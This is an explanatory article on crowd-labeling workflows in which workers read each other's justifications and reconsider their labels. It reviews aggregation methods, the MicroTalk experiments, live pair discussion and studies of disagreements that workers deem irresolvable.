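# Crowdsourcing workflows in which workers exchange justifications before relabeling

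## Why would anyone let crowd workers argue about a label?

Crowd labeling is a way of sorting large amounts of data by hand. A requester, the person or organisation that wants the labels, splits the data into small items (a photograph, a sentence, a product review) and posts them on an online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Crowd workers read the guidelines and choose a label for each item from a fixed list, earning a small sum per task. Developers of machine-learning systems buy many of these labels because they train their systems on examples that people have already labeled.

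Most labeling projects keep workers from seeing each other's answers. A few workflows instead show a worker the written reason of someone who chose a different label, then ask whether the worker wants to change their answer. This takes more time and money than a simple vote, and it gives up the independence between workers' labels that statisticians value. The case for it starts from a weakness in having workers label separately.

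### Many labels, one answer

Single workers make mistakes, so requesters usually buy several labels for each item. Sun, Kotek and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Human-Labeled Data through Dynamic Automatic Conflict Resolution*, describe this routine in a commercial project at Apple. Workers get guidelines, more than one of them labels each request, and a later step, called aggregation, produces a consensus label that the project records as the truth.

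The simplest aggregation rule is majority vote, and it often does well. Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016), in *MicroTalk*, cite a 2008 result in which a crowd of ten novices reached 75% accuracy on language tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text. Majority vote is also what most people use. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), a survey of how published datasets came about, found it in 34% of labeling datasets, more than any other method. (For 46% the survey could not tell how the creators had settled disagreements, which is a little alarming.)

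A plain vote gives careless and careful workers equal weight, so requesters add gold questions, whose answers they already know, and dismiss or give less weight to workers who fail them. Sun and colleagues list three drawbacks. Good gold questions take effort to write, so there are seldom many. A worker's results on them may not reflect performance on the real items, which may be harder or simply different. A small group of workers who share information can identify the gold questions.

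Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to weight people's answers without gold questions. They studied errors in patient records, but the model applies directly to crowdsourcing. Each item has one true answer, which nobody knows. Each worker has a table of the probabilities that they respond *r* when the true answer is *a*. For somebody sorting photographs of sharks, one entry might be a 30% chance of labeling a tiger shark "great white".

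The requester could work out the likely answers from the error tables, or fill in the tables by counting from the answers, but has neither. Expectation maximization starts by guessing one and then improves both in turns. According to the documentation for Toloka's *DawidSkene*, a software version of the method, the E-step estimates the probability of each answer for each item from the workers' responses, the current error tables and how common each label is. The M-step then re-estimates the error tables from those probabilities. The program repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

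The gain over a majority vote can be large. Suppose one worker who is right 90% of the time says "tiger shark", five workers who are each right 60% of the time say "great white", and the two answers were equally likely beforehand. The first worker's label multiplies the odds of a tiger shark by 0.9/0.1 = 9. The other five labels together multiply the odds of a great white by (0.6/0.4)⁵, about 7.6. Tiger shark is therefore slightly more likely, even though five of the six workers chose great white.

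That multiplication assumes that, given the true answer, each worker errs independently of the others. If four of the five had copied the fifth, the requester would have only one independent opinion, and the right factor would be 1.5. Errors may not be independent even when nobody copies, because a murky photograph makes every worker more likely to mislabel it. Later models add a difficulty term for this reason. In the simplest one tested in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026), the chance of a correct label is 1/(1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)). A worker of ability 1 labels an item of difficulty 0 correctly 73% of the time, and an item of difficulty 2 only 27% of the time.

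### When most workers are wrong

A figure like 27% is where aggregation turns against the requester. Take an item with two possible labels on which each worker has a 40% chance of being right, and let five workers vote independently. The chance that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² = 0.230. For exactly four it is 0.077, and for all five 0.010. So the majority is right about 32% of the time, which is worse than asking one person. Buying more labels makes it worse still:

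| Workers voting | Majority right, if each worker is right 60% of the time | Majority right, if each worker is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Assigning more workers to the same item amplifies whatever tendency the crowd already has. Drapeau and colleagues cite ZenCrowd, an elaborate 2012 system for matching names in text to the things they refer to, which could not exceed 85% precision however many workers its builders assigned.

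Weighted models can give more influence to an expert whose skill shows on other items, as in the shark example, but they are only a partial solution because they have to learn who the experts are from the same labels. Where the majority is often wrong, the model scores workers who agree with the majority as accurate and dissenters as unreliable, so each round strengthens the wrong answer. Drapeau and colleagues explain this through expectation maximization, which always converges but may settle on a local maximum, a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. *Graph Mining Meets Crowdsourcing* (2019) likewise criticizes most aggregation algorithms for implicitly strengthening the majority answer.

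A deeper reason is that the labels alone can't always show whether workers are mostly right or mostly wrong, a problem Wullschleger and colleagues run into. With two labels and a simple model, a set of responses that fits workers who are right 80% of the time fits just as well if every true answer is reversed and the workers are right 20% of the time. The researchers deal with this by carefully choosing a starting point, the majority vote. That choice is sensible, but it in effect assumes that the crowd is mostly right.

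Checking for consistency doesn't expose the problem either. Sun and colleagues estimate accuracy by running the same project twice and taking the square root of the share of items that get the same label both times. If 81% of the labels match, the estimated accuracy is 90%. This works only if errors are spread randomly across many possible labels. If most people mistake an old tiger shark with faded stripes for a great white, both runs will return "great white", and the shared mistake will raise the accuracy estimate.

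Suppose one worker knows to look at the snout. In a vote, that knowledge affects only one label. Drapeau and colleagues partly blame the "insistence on worker independence", because isolated workers have no way to convince each other. A worker who could write "look at the snout, it's too blunt for a great white" might persuade the others. Letting workers argue relies on the opposite assumption, that a right answer with a reason attached is more persuasive than a wrong one.

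### Two older reasons to take the bet

People were asked to give reasons and then think again long before crowdsourcing existed. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) described a RAND Corporation procedure for getting a reliable consensus from a group of experts. The experts never meet. They answer a series of questionnaires, and between rounds the organisers tell them what the group thinks.

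*DELPHI PROCESS* (Brown, 1968) illustrates the method with a forecast of world population in the year 2000. In the first round, each expert writes down a number. In the second, each sees the median and the range of the middle half of the answers, may revise their own, and gives reasons. Some expect a low figure because birth control will spread, others a high one because medicine will cut the death rate. In the third round, the experts read a summary of those reasons and say which ones fail to convince them and why. In the fourth, they read the objections and give a final number. The median of these final numbers is the group's answer.

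Anonymity is meant to prevent the problems Brown lists in face-to-face discussion: one forceful person dominates, people want the group's approval, and few will take back what they have said aloud. Dalkey and Helmer, in a passage reproduced in the method guide Sustainability Methods, also worried about people "swayed by persuasively stated opinions of others". The method's inventors wanted people to change their minds because of the reasons others gave, but not because of how persuasively those reasons were worded.

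In the original Delphi experiment, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a set amount. Brown reports that the largest estimate was about 100 times the smallest in the first round and about 3 times the smallest in the fifth, but nobody could check the estimates against a true answer. A later test at RAND used almanac questions with known numerical answers. One group of staff members answered over four rounds with feedback, and a control group answered over two rounds without it. The feedback group reached a sharper consensus, but its estimates were no more accurate than the control group's second-round ones. In two graduate seminars in business forecasting, students who used Delphi forecast 16 economic series more accurately than students who talked freely. But both groups exchanged views, so a requester can learn little from the result about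 whether to allow exchange at all.

The idea also draws on a theory of what reasoning is for. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Mercier and Sperber proposed that human reasoning evolved mainly to persuade others and to judge their arguments. On this view, people who think alone mostly find support for what they already believe, because reasoning is built for debate. A listener can correct them, since the listener has no stake in the speaker's conclusion and wants to avoid being misled. Reasoning should therefore work best between people who disagree.

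Mercier and Sperber's most striking evidence comes from the Wason selection task. A person sees four cards, such as A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They have to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The right choice is A and 7. About 10% of people get it when working alone, but success reached 80% in the group experiments that Mercier and Sperber cite. One member who understands the problem can convince the rest, a pattern psychologists call "truth wins".

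According to Mercier and Sperber, transcripts show that most participants change their answer only after an argument has persuaded them that it was wrong, rather than simply following whoever seems clever. They add that general intelligence correlates only 0.33 with success on the task, so deferring to the clever member would be a poor strategy anyway. Trying harder in company doesn't seem to explain the groups' success either, since paying people, even substantial sums, generally fails to improve their reasoning.

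The evidence that "truth wins" is good for tasks with a demonstrably correct answer inside a shared system such as logic or mathematics, and the participants could question each other. A crowd worker may get a single paragraph from a stranger and no chance to reply. Motivation also matters. In one persuasion experiment that Mercier and Sperber describe, students whom a proposed exam would affect responded much more to strong arguments than to weak ones. It is unclear whether a worker on their fortieth item of the afternoon would read a counter-argument that carefully.

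### What influence costs

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, note that researchers have traditionally treated independent judgment as a prerequisite for the "wisdom of the crowd". Workers' judgments are no longer independent once they read each other's reasons.

A requester who lets workers argue is betting that the exchange will correct more workers than it misleads. Let *p* be the share of workers who are right at first. The correction rate *c* is the share of initially wrong workers who switch to the right label after the exchange, and the misleading rate *m* is the share of initially right workers who switch to a wrong one. If everyone sees an opposing reason, the share who are right afterwards is *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*c*, so the exchange helps only if *c*/*m* is larger than *p*/(1 − *p*).

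If 40% of workers start with the right label for an item, argument improves accuracy when the share of wrong workers it corrects is more than two thirds of the share of right workers it misleads. If 80% start out right, the correction rate has to be more than four times the misleading rate. Argument can therefore help most on the items where voting does worst, and it can do harm on easy items.

With invented values of 40% for *p*, 50% for the correction rate and 20% for the misleading rate, 62% of workers end up right. If their errors were still independent, a majority of five would now be right about 72% of the time instead of 32%. But their errors are not independent if all five read the same justification, which could lead them all to the right answer if it is clear, or to the wrong one if it is persuasive but mistaken. A Dawid-Skene model that treats the revised labels as five separate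 observations would then greatly overstate the certainty of the result.

### The common pattern, and two kinds of item

The workflows differ in detail but follow the same basic steps. A worker labels an item alone. Some or all workers then write a justification, a free-text reason for other workers to read. Next, a worker sees a justification for a label other than their own and either keeps or changes their first label, a step called reconsideration. The exchange can be synchronous, with workers talking live, or asynchronous, with later workers reading what earlier ones wrote, as in the MicroTalk workflow of Drapeau and colleagues.

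What workers can achieve by exchanging justifications before relabeling depends on the item. Some items have a gold answer, which experts or official guidelines fixed in advance. A shark's species, for example, doesn't depend on what the crowd thinks, so a researcher can count how many workers switched to the right answer and how many switched away from it, and judge whether arguing helped. Drapeau and colleagues built their method for objective questions like this.

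Moral items, which ask whether conduct is right, wrong, acceptable or blameworthy, have no agreed gold answer. The standard tools for combining labels fit them badly. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) observes that Dawid-Skene assumes a single true class per item and collapses the spread of opinion. Suppose ten workers judge whether a man may read his teenage daughter's messages, and six say yes and four say no. If the model rates every worker as 80% accurate and starts from even odds, the two extra yes votes give odds of 4², or 16 to 1, which is 94% certainty that he may read them, even though the workers were nearly split.

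Schaekermann and colleagues treat disagreement itself as information and let workers mark a case as irresolvable. A change of label is also harder to interpret on a moral item. When a worker reads an opposing reason and moves from "acceptable" to "wrong", the researcher can record the switch and the reason that preceded it, but has no answer key to determine whether the switch was a correction or a mistake.

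## How does a justify-and-reconsider workflow run, and does it raise accuracy?

In MicroTalk, which Drapeau and colleagues built in 2016, crowd workers read each other's reasons without meeting. The workflow raised accuracy in its designers' experiments, moderately for ordinary workers and a lot for a selected group. But those experiments used only 20 sentences, all with the same right answer. Some of the strongest evidence that exchanging reasons helps comes from a different setup, in which workers chat live.

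### Did Bush live in the United States?

Drapeau and colleagues tested MicroTalk on relation extraction, which turns sentences into database entries such as "Ian Khama, lived in, Botswana". Each item pairs a sentence with a claim that a person lived in a place, and the worker marks the claim true or false. The gold answers follow official guidelines. Working or being born in a city doesn't count as living there, but holding national office counts as living in the country. Workers may use only what they can infer from the sentence, even if they know more.

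One example is a sentence criticizing Bush and "his secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice" for showing little interest in compromise proposals that the United States should be ready to press. The claim to label is that Bush lived in the United States, and the correct label is "true".

A good justification from one worker pointed out that the words "his secretary of state" identify this Bush as the president, who would therefore have to live in the US. That gives a doubtful reader something to check, because the phrase is in the sentence and the rule about national office is in the guidelines. Another worker wrote only "He was president". The label is right, but the reason comes from memory and does little for someone who chose "false" because the sentence never calls Bush president. (A third worker offered "I lived through that disaster", which is heartfelt but not evidence.)

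Accurate workers could also argue well for the wrong label. One of them reasoned explicitly about the sentence but mistakenly suggested that Bush might have led the country negotiating with the United States.

### One item, worker by worker

Before any real work, MicroTalk's recruits study the guidelines and label five gold questions, justifying each label. Those who get at least three right go on. Each task then pays five cents, with a five-cent bonus for a high-quality argument and another for ending on the right label after reconsidering. For each item, the program takes workers one at a time and follows four rules:

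1. The worker labels the item (the Assess task).
2. If the program has no justification on file for that label, the worker writes one (Justify).
3. If it has a justification on file for the opposite label, the worker reads it and keeps or changes the label (Reconsider).
4. If a worker who has just written a justification then switches sides, the program deletes what they wrote, since its own author found the other argument better.

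When the budget for the item runs out, the program combines everyone's final labels, either by majority vote or with expectation maximization.

Rule 2 asks for a reason from the very first worker, before anyone has disagreed. The alternative is to wait for a disagreement and only then start collecting reasons. Suppose five workers' first labels are true, true, false, false, true, and that nobody changes their mind. The two policies then produce these tasks:

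| Worker | First label | Reasons requested early | Reasons requested late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | Assess, Justify | Assess |
| 2 | True | Assess | Assess |
| 3 | False | Assess, Justify, Reconsider | Assess, Justify |
| 4 | False | Assess, Reconsider | Assess |
| 5 | True | Assess, Reconsider | Assess, Justify, Reconsider |
| Total | | 10 tasks, 3 of them Reconsider | 8 tasks, 1 of them Reconsider |

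Under the late policy, worker 3 disagrees with two people who have already left without giving a reason, so worker 3 has no justification to read. Worker 4 has the same problem. The late policy needs two more workers and 12 tasks in all to reach three reconsiderations, which costs 60 cents instead of 50. If all five workers had said "true", the early policy would have wasted one justification, or five cents. That is the most it can waste on an item, so Drapeau and colleagues chose to ask early.

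Even under the early policy, workers 1 and 2 never read an opposing reason, because the exchange is asynchronous and they have left by the time worker 3 writes one. Drapeau and colleagues thought live debate would be more natural and have many advantages, but they put it off because keeping workers on call is expensive.

The program also keeps the first surviving justification for each label, whatever its quality. If the first person to say "true" about Bush writes "He was president", the program shows only that argument to everyone who later says "false".

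Some plausible variations failed in early trials. Workers who saw an argument for each side before choosing a label were no more likely to choose correctly. A form that made workers cite numbered rules from the guidelines was cumbersome, so the final version gives them an empty text box.

### Where the twelve points came from

Drapeau and colleagues tested whether the workflow makes individual workers more accurate. They had 51 people only label ten of the sentences, while another 116 labeled each sentence, justified the label and then reconsidered it after reading an argument for the other side. The first group was right 59% of the time and the second 71%, a gap that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.0003).

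Most of the twelve-point gap in accuracy existed before workers reconsidered their labels. In the three-task group, 66% of the labels that workers gave before reading the opposing argument on a sentence were correct, which leaves five points attributable to reconsideration.

The other seven are harder to explain, because a worker chooses the first label before justifying it. Perhaps people label more carefully when they know they will have to give a reason. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020) reports results consistent with this. Workers on Mechanical Turk rated how relevant web pages were to a search and gave reasons for their ratings. Over 10,000 judgments, the ratings were more reliable, and experienced workers needed almost no extra time to add the reasons. A requester may therefore get part of MicroTalk's benefit without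 showing workers each other's reasons.

Workers may also have improved with practice. By the fifth sentence, a worker in the three-task group had written four justifications and read four opposing ones, and may have learned the rule about national office by doing so. Drapeau and colleagues say that separating the effects of justifying and reconsidering would take further experiments.

The researchers also tested whether better arguments would have a larger effect. On five sentences, workers read an argument written either by another worker or by the researchers. They changed their label 20% of the time after reading a worker's argument and 46% of the time after reading the researchers'. But the share of changes that went to the right label did not differ significantly between the two kinds of argument. Final accuracy was 71% with workers' arguments and 80% with the researchers', a difference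 just short of the usual standard for significance (p = 0.08).

Accuracy could rise with more switching even if each switch was no more likely to be correct. The figures are consistent if both groups started out about 64% right and about two thirds of all switches were corrections. Then 20 switches per 100 labels would raise accuracy by about 7 points, and 46 would raise it by about 16. On this reading, the researchers' skill made people switch more often but not more selectively. That raises accuracy when most switches are corrections, but if most were errors, the same skill would make accuracy fall faster.

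### Choosing workers by how they write

In an early prototype, bad arguments talked nearly as many workers out of right labels as good arguments talked out of wrong ones. Drapeau and colleagues responded by looking for "discerning workers", people who change their minds for good reasons and ignore bad ones. They tried questions from the American law school admission test, with inconsistent results. Picking the people who wrote the longest justifications worked well. In the end they settled on the complexity of a worker's writing, which they measured with the Flesch-Kincaid grade level:

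grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The result is roughly the years of schooling a reader needs. "He was president" has three words and five syllables, so it scores about 5. The good justification about Bush, a single 33-word sentence, scores about 14, and the mistaken argument that Bush might have led another country scores about 12. The formula measures the length of words and sentences, so its scores don't show whether an argument is valid. At most, they show which people tend to write in a certain way.

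MicroTalk's filter counts a worker as discerning if at least four of the five justifications they write in training score above the median for the whole group. Drapeau and colleagues applied this filter to the 116 people in the three-task group. The discerning workers' first labels were 63% right, slightly below the 66% for everyone. After reconsidering, they reached 78%, against 71% for everyone. The filter therefore selected people who gained more from an opposing argument, about 15 points compared with 5 for the whole group.

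The paper's summary reports an improvement in accuracy from 58% to 78%, which slightly overstates the gain because it compares unfiltered workers who only labeled with filtered workers who also argued. Among the same workers, accuracy rose from 63% before reconsidering to 78% after.

### The whole workflow at equal cost

A requester could spend the money for justifications on more labels instead, so Drapeau and colleagues compared MicroTalk with Simply Ask, a workflow in which workers only label. They collected answers on all 20 sentences from 37 people using MicroTalk and 68 using Simply Ask. They then simulated hiring workers from each pool in random order until a fixed budget per sentence ran out, and repeated this 1,000 times at each budget.

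Spending more on Simply Ask did little to improve its accuracy, because its answers settled after three or four workers. Its accuracy never exceeded 65% and ended at 58% with a majority vote and 64% with expectation maximization. MicroTalk with discerning workers and expectation maximization reached 77% at 40 cents per sentence and 84% at best. On 20 sentences, that is about 17 correct, compared with 12 or 13 for the two versions of Simply Ask.

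Without the filter, MicroTalk only matched Simply Ask at 30 cents per sentence, enough to buy six plain labels.

Those prices leave out workers' time and the cost of training, including training people whom the filter then rejects. Workers took a median of 25 minutes to finish the 20 sentences with MicroTalk and 15 minutes with Simply Ask. The discerning workers ran out at $1.20 per sentence, which pays for 24 tasks. A worker who labels and reconsiders uses two tasks, so about a dozen of the 37 workers were probably discerning. If training pays the usual five cents per task, its five labels and five justifications cost 50 cents per recruit, or about $1.50 for every discerning worker found. Such a worker then earns roughly $2 for all 20 sentences. The training cost would hardly matter on a job with thousands of sentences, but it could nearly double the price of a small one.

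### Twenty sentences, one answer

The biggest problem with these results is the choice of sentences. Drapeau and colleagues wanted hard ones, so they ranked sentences by how much earlier workers' labels differed from the gold answers. From the 25 hardest, they used the 20 in which the person did live in the place. The right label was therefore always "true", and a worker who marked everything "true" without reading would have scored 100%.

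If MicroTalk only made people more likely to answer "true", raising the rate from 59% to 71% whatever the sentence, it would still produce the 12-point gain in accuracy on the 20 true sentences. On 20 false sentences, accuracy would fall from 41% to 29%, and over all 40 it would stay at 50%.

Such a drift is plausible. Workers who said "true" also read arguments for "false", so both sides had an equal chance to persuade. But "he has a secretary of state, so he holds national office" may be an easier kind of argument to make than "the sentence doesn't say so". If so, arguments for "true" would tend to win even where "true" is wrong. Drapeau and colleagues' data can't distinguish this effect from workers recognising sound reasoning. Including equally hard sentences whose correct answer was "false" would have made that possible.

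In the test with 116 workers, the researchers took the opposing arguments from an earlier run and favoured authors who had been most accurate on the other sentences. This required gold answers, which a requester doesn't have for the items that need labeling, so the 71% may be higher than such a requester could expect from arguments chosen without an answer key. Because every gold answer was "true", the most accurate authors were also those who had said "true" most often. The complete workflow avoids this selection problem because it shows whichever justification is on file.

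Dropout could also have raised the three-task group's accuracy, because writing reasons is tedious and careless workers may be the first to quit. Drapeau and colleagues found no significant difference in dropout rates between the two groups, but they couldn't rule out that different sorts of people had stayed. This casts doubt on the seven-point gain that appeared before reconsideration, because that gain comes from comparing the two groups. It has less bearing on the rise from 66% to 71%, where the same people labeled the same sentences twice.

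The filter's success is less certain than it looks, because the researchers applied it after the workers had finished. They had tried other ways of picking workers, and they could see how accuracy changed with the cutoff. With enough filters and cutoffs to choose from, one will probably look good by luck. The comparison with Simply Ask tested the filter again, but with the same 20 sentences and about a dozen discerning workers. Shuffling those workers 1,000 times shows how much their order matters, but gives little evidence of how a different dozen would do.

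MicroTalk's experiments are fair evidence that workers label sentences like these more accurately after justifying and reconsidering their labels. The 84% figure is much less reliable, because it depends on the filter and on sentences that were all true. Schaekermann and colleagues later reused the sentences in a controlled test of live discussion and found that it also raised accuracy.

### Letting workers talk

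In *Working in Pairs*, Ho and Yin (2018) tested live discussion between pairs of workers on three kinds of job: telling Siberian huskies from malamutes in photographs, reading license plates, and transcribing about five seconds of speech. In a discussion task, two workers first answered separately, then saw each other's answers, chatted for up to two minutes, and each gave a final answer.

Ho and Yin designed their experiment so that neither group would attract a particular kind of worker, such as people who disliked talking to strangers. Everyone signed up for the same four solo tasks and two discussion tasks. Half the workers began with the discussion tasks and half with solo tasks, without knowing the order in advance, and Ho and Yin compared the two groups on their first two tasks.

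Discussion lowered the error rate on all three tasks, each of which had between 250 and 388 workers. The transcription results are especially useful alongside MicroTalk's because a general shift towards one answer wouldn't help workers read a license plate. For about 20% of the dog photographs, most solo workers chose the wrong breed no matter how many people voted, compared with around 10% among workers who had talked.

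Ho and Yin also tested whether workers try harder when they know a partner is waiting. These workers spent longer on the dog photographs before the chat, 21 seconds instead of 16, but the answers they gave on their own improved significantly only in the speech task. In all three tasks, answers improved during the conversation. In the chat logs, partners explained their choices, admitted doubt and worked out unclear characters together. One worker pointed out that a speaker pronounced "was" with a v-sound. A MicroTalk worker could also write that down, but couldn't listen again with a partner and agree on what they heard.

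The benefit didn't carry over to the next two solo tasks, where people who had just discussed two items did no better than people who hadn't. In a further experiment on the nutrients in meals, workers improved on later solo items only when those items shared a concept with the earlier ones and an expert had explained the answer. These results make it a little less likely that MicroTalk's workers reached 66% by learning from the arguments on earlier sentences, though those sentences did share a few rules, the condition most favourable to learning.

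Discussion doesn't help with every task. Duan, Ho and Yin (2020), in *Does Exposure to Diverse Perspectives Mitigate Biases in Crowdwork?*, trained workers to tell apart two styles of computer-generated faces. Some workers saw training examples that differed mainly in skin color, and others saw ones that differed mainly in hair color. Pairs then discussed new images for up to two minutes. Pairs with different training did slightly better than people working alone (p = 0.057), but no better than pairs with the same training. On the hardest images, they had no advantage.

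In the other half of the study, workers decided whether political statements were factual claims or opinions. Discussion made no significant difference on this task, whether or not the partners shared a political outlook. Duan and colleagues suspect that two minutes of discussion was too short, since partners exchanged only about three messages per item. Some workers also failed to understand what their partner meant.

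The result on hard faces seems to conflict with MicroTalk, whose sentences were hard by design, but the two tasks may be hard for different reasons. A sentence like the one about Bush is hard because people overlook a rule or a phrase, which another worker can point out in a line of text. The hardest faces differed only slightly in both skin and hair, so a partner had little to point out. If so, exchange should help when workers miss something a colleague can show them, and help much less when the evidence itself is faint.

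### The price of a conversation

Getting two or three workers online at the same time is hard. Ho and Yin matched workers as they arrived. Anyone without a partner after three minutes could do the tasks alone or accept five cents to wait another three minutes.

Schaekermann and colleagues instead ran group discussions in four stages that began an hour apart. The system emailed workers five minutes before each new stage, and they had three minutes to join once it began. Of 316 workers, 78% finished all four stages and 13% left after the first. The researchers discarded 110 of 418 groups because too few people remained or the lone dissenter had left.

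*Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd* (Khadar, Runningen and colleagues, 2025) puts the time at up to four hours for ten items. That must include the gaps between stages, since Schaekermann and colleagues report about 15 minutes of work per stage, or about an hour for all four. That is still about six minutes per item, while MicroTalk's workers spent about 75 seconds per sentence. Workers who completed all four stages earned at least $6, including a $2 bonus for finishing. That is at least 60 cents per item, compared with 10 or 15 cents before bonuses for a MicroTalk worker who met a disagreement.

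Later designers tried to support real conversation between workers without scheduling appointments. According to Khadar and colleagues, Cicero, a 2019 system, pairs people who are working on the same task from the start, so it doesn't need timed stages. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) contrasts live systems like Cicero with MicroTalk's simpler method, in which people reflect on a stored reason. Live partners can quickly address the exact point in dispute. Chen and Zhang also cite Cicero for the importance of training workers to argue well.

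Conversation also makes workers' labels less independent of one another. In *Leveraging peer communication to enhance crowdsourcing*, Tang, Ho and Yin (2019) developed a method that decides, as labels come in, whether and when to pay for a discussion within a fixed budget, accounting for both the lost independence and the extra expense. The method gave the requester more value for the money than the baselines they compared it with.

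## Which disagreements does discussion resolve, and which remain?

In 2018, Schaekermann and colleagues let crowd workers end a discussion by declaring the case irresolvable. Groups failed to agree more often when members said that the label was vaguely defined, that the text supported both answers, or that the answer was a matter of taste. The same research group later ran similar discussions among medical experts, who also sometimes failed to agree. How often they did so seems to have depended a lot on how long they could argue.

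### Three workers, one dissenter

The 2018 study had two tasks with 40 short texts each. For the relation task, Schaekermann and colleagues took sentences from MicroTalk's dataset and asked workers whether each one expressed a link between a person and a place, such as living or dying there. Gold answers exist for 25 of the 40 sentences. For the sarcasm task, workers judged whether an Amazon product review was sarcastic, without being given a definition of sarcasm. Here is an invented example: "Five stars. My neighbours now know exactly when I make a smoothie."

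In the first of the four stages, each of the 316 workers labeled ten texts alone, highlighted the words that supported each label, and guessed whether other people would agree. The software then formed groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two.

In the second stage, every member had to post at least one comment, under a pseudonym, explaining their label. In the third, they posted at least one more comment, and then each privately chose one of the two labels or "irresolvable" as a final answer. In the fourth, they saw everyone's final answers and were asked why the group had or hadn't agreed.

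Two details of the design discouraged workers from faking agreement. Workers couldn't see each other's final answers before choosing their own, and those with few disputed texts got extra texts to label, so nobody could shorten the job by guessing the popular answer in the first stage.

The researchers counted a case as resolved only if the whole group chose the same ordinary label. A case therefore stayed unresolved if all three people voted "irresolvable", or if two said "sarcastic" and the third gave up.

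### Measuring a split

To compare how much workers disagreed on the two tasks, Schaekermann and colleagues used entropy, a measure of how evenly the labels for a text are divided. If *p* is the share of workers who chose "sarcastic", the entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If five workers all choose the same label, the entropy is 0. A 4–1 split gives 0.72, a 3–2 split gives 0.97, and an even split gives 1, the maximum. The average was 0.85 for the sarcasm task, which is the entropy of a 72–28 split, and 0.61 for the relation task, which is the entropy of an 85–15 split.

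This gap describes these 80 texts better than it describes sarcasm in general, though the researchers took it as confirmation that sarcasm is the more subjective task. They had chosen only reviews on which five earlier labelers had split 3–2, so high entropy was to be expected. The relation sentences were also difficult, but they had not been chosen for an almost even split.

Entropy also can't show why people disagree. Five workers who split 3–2 because two of them missed a word produce the same entropy, 0.97, as five who split 3–2 because they have different ideas of sarcasm. The formula also can't count workers who think the item has no answer. *Quantifying Ambiguity in Categorical Annotations* (2025) proposes a measure that can, which adapts a related formula called quadratic entropy to include a "can't solve" option.

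Workers weren't very good at predicting which texts would be disputed. In fewer than 1% of their predictions, they expected most people to disagree with them. Schaekermann and colleagues scored the predictions by averaging the shares of disputed and undisputed texts that workers identified correctly, so guessing would score 50%. Workers scored 61% on the relation task and no better than chance on sarcasm. Their mistakes were usually missed disputes rather than false alarms. A requester who asks workers which items need discussion would therefore overlook many of them.

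### Six reasons to disagree

Workers could choose one or more of six explanations for a disagreement, or write their own:

- **Fuzzy definition:** other people may define sarcasm, or the relation, differently.
- **Missing context:** the text leaves out something important, such as what the product is.
- **Contradictory evidence:** some features of the text support one label and some support the other.
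- **Important details:** the text contains details that people could easily miss.
- **Expertise needed:** someone with more experience might see something the worker doesn't.
- **Subjective case:** the answer depends heavily on personal preference and taste.

The smoothie review has contradictory evidence, since its five stars suggest praise but its mention of the neighbours suggests a complaint. It also lacks context, because a reader who knew how loud the blender was could probably tell which the reviewer meant.

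Schaekermann and colleagues asked for these explanations before and after discussion. Workers' answers differed significantly between the two tasks on three of the six:

| Explanation | Relation, before | Sarcasm, before | Relation, after | Sarcasm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing context | 49% | 4% | 24% | 4% |
| Contradictory evidence | 18% | 43% | 11% | 23% |
| Fuzzy definition | no significant difference | no significant difference | 28% | 43% |

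In the relation task, workers who expected disagreement before discussion most often attributed it to missing context, although the guidelines told them to use only what the sentence supports. After discussion, the percentage choosing that explanation halved. Discussion may have reminded people of the rule, but the two percentages come from somewhat different people, because only workers who expected disagreement had to explain it beforehand, while everyone in a group had to afterwards.

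In comments at the end of the study, workers on the relation task described pointing out details in the sentence that others had overlooked, or correcting an assumption. One group settled its case by going back to the definition of living somewhere. Workers on the sarcasm task complained about the "lack of instruction on what constitutes a sarcastic review". Some disputes there were also easy to resolve. One worker realised on rereading that the whole review was a joke, but another concluded that the answer depends on how people view sarcasm.

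### What went with getting stuck

Schaekermann and colleagues then looked for features that distinguished resolved cases from unresolved ones. They focused on the ten most disputed texts in each task, each discussed by up to 16 separate groups. They used logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature changes the odds of an outcome with the other features held constant. For example, a coefficient of −2.16 multiplies the odds by e^−2.16, or about 0.12.

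The table converts their coefficients into probabilities for a group that would otherwise have a 50% chance of resolving its case:

| Change in the group | Coefficient | New chance of resolving |
|---|---|---|
| Every member calls the case subjective, instead of none | −2.16 | 10% |
| Every member blames contradictory evidence, instead of none | −1.48 | 19% |
| Every member blames a fuzzy definition, instead of none | −1.45 | 19% |
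| All members write equal amounts, instead of one writing almost nothing | −1.49 | 18% |
| Two against one, instead of one against one | −0.67 | 34% |
| Sarcasm task, instead of relation task | +0.61 (not significant) | 65% |

If only one member of a trio calls the case subjective, the chance falls from 50% to about 33%.

The first three rows fit the idea that discussion fails when people lack a shared standard for the label. But workers chose these explanations in the third stage, along with their final answers, and failing to persuade someone for two rounds may well lead a worker to decide that the case was subjective. The researchers also had the explanations that workers gave before the discussion. Using those to predict the outcome would have been a stronger test, and more useful to a requester deciding whether a discussion is worth paying for.

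The result for equal contributions surprised Schaekermann and colleagues, because people usually consider balanced discussion good. Equal word counts may be a symptom of a stalemate, since a worker who is convinced by the first good argument has little reason to keep typing, while two stubborn workers keep answering each other.

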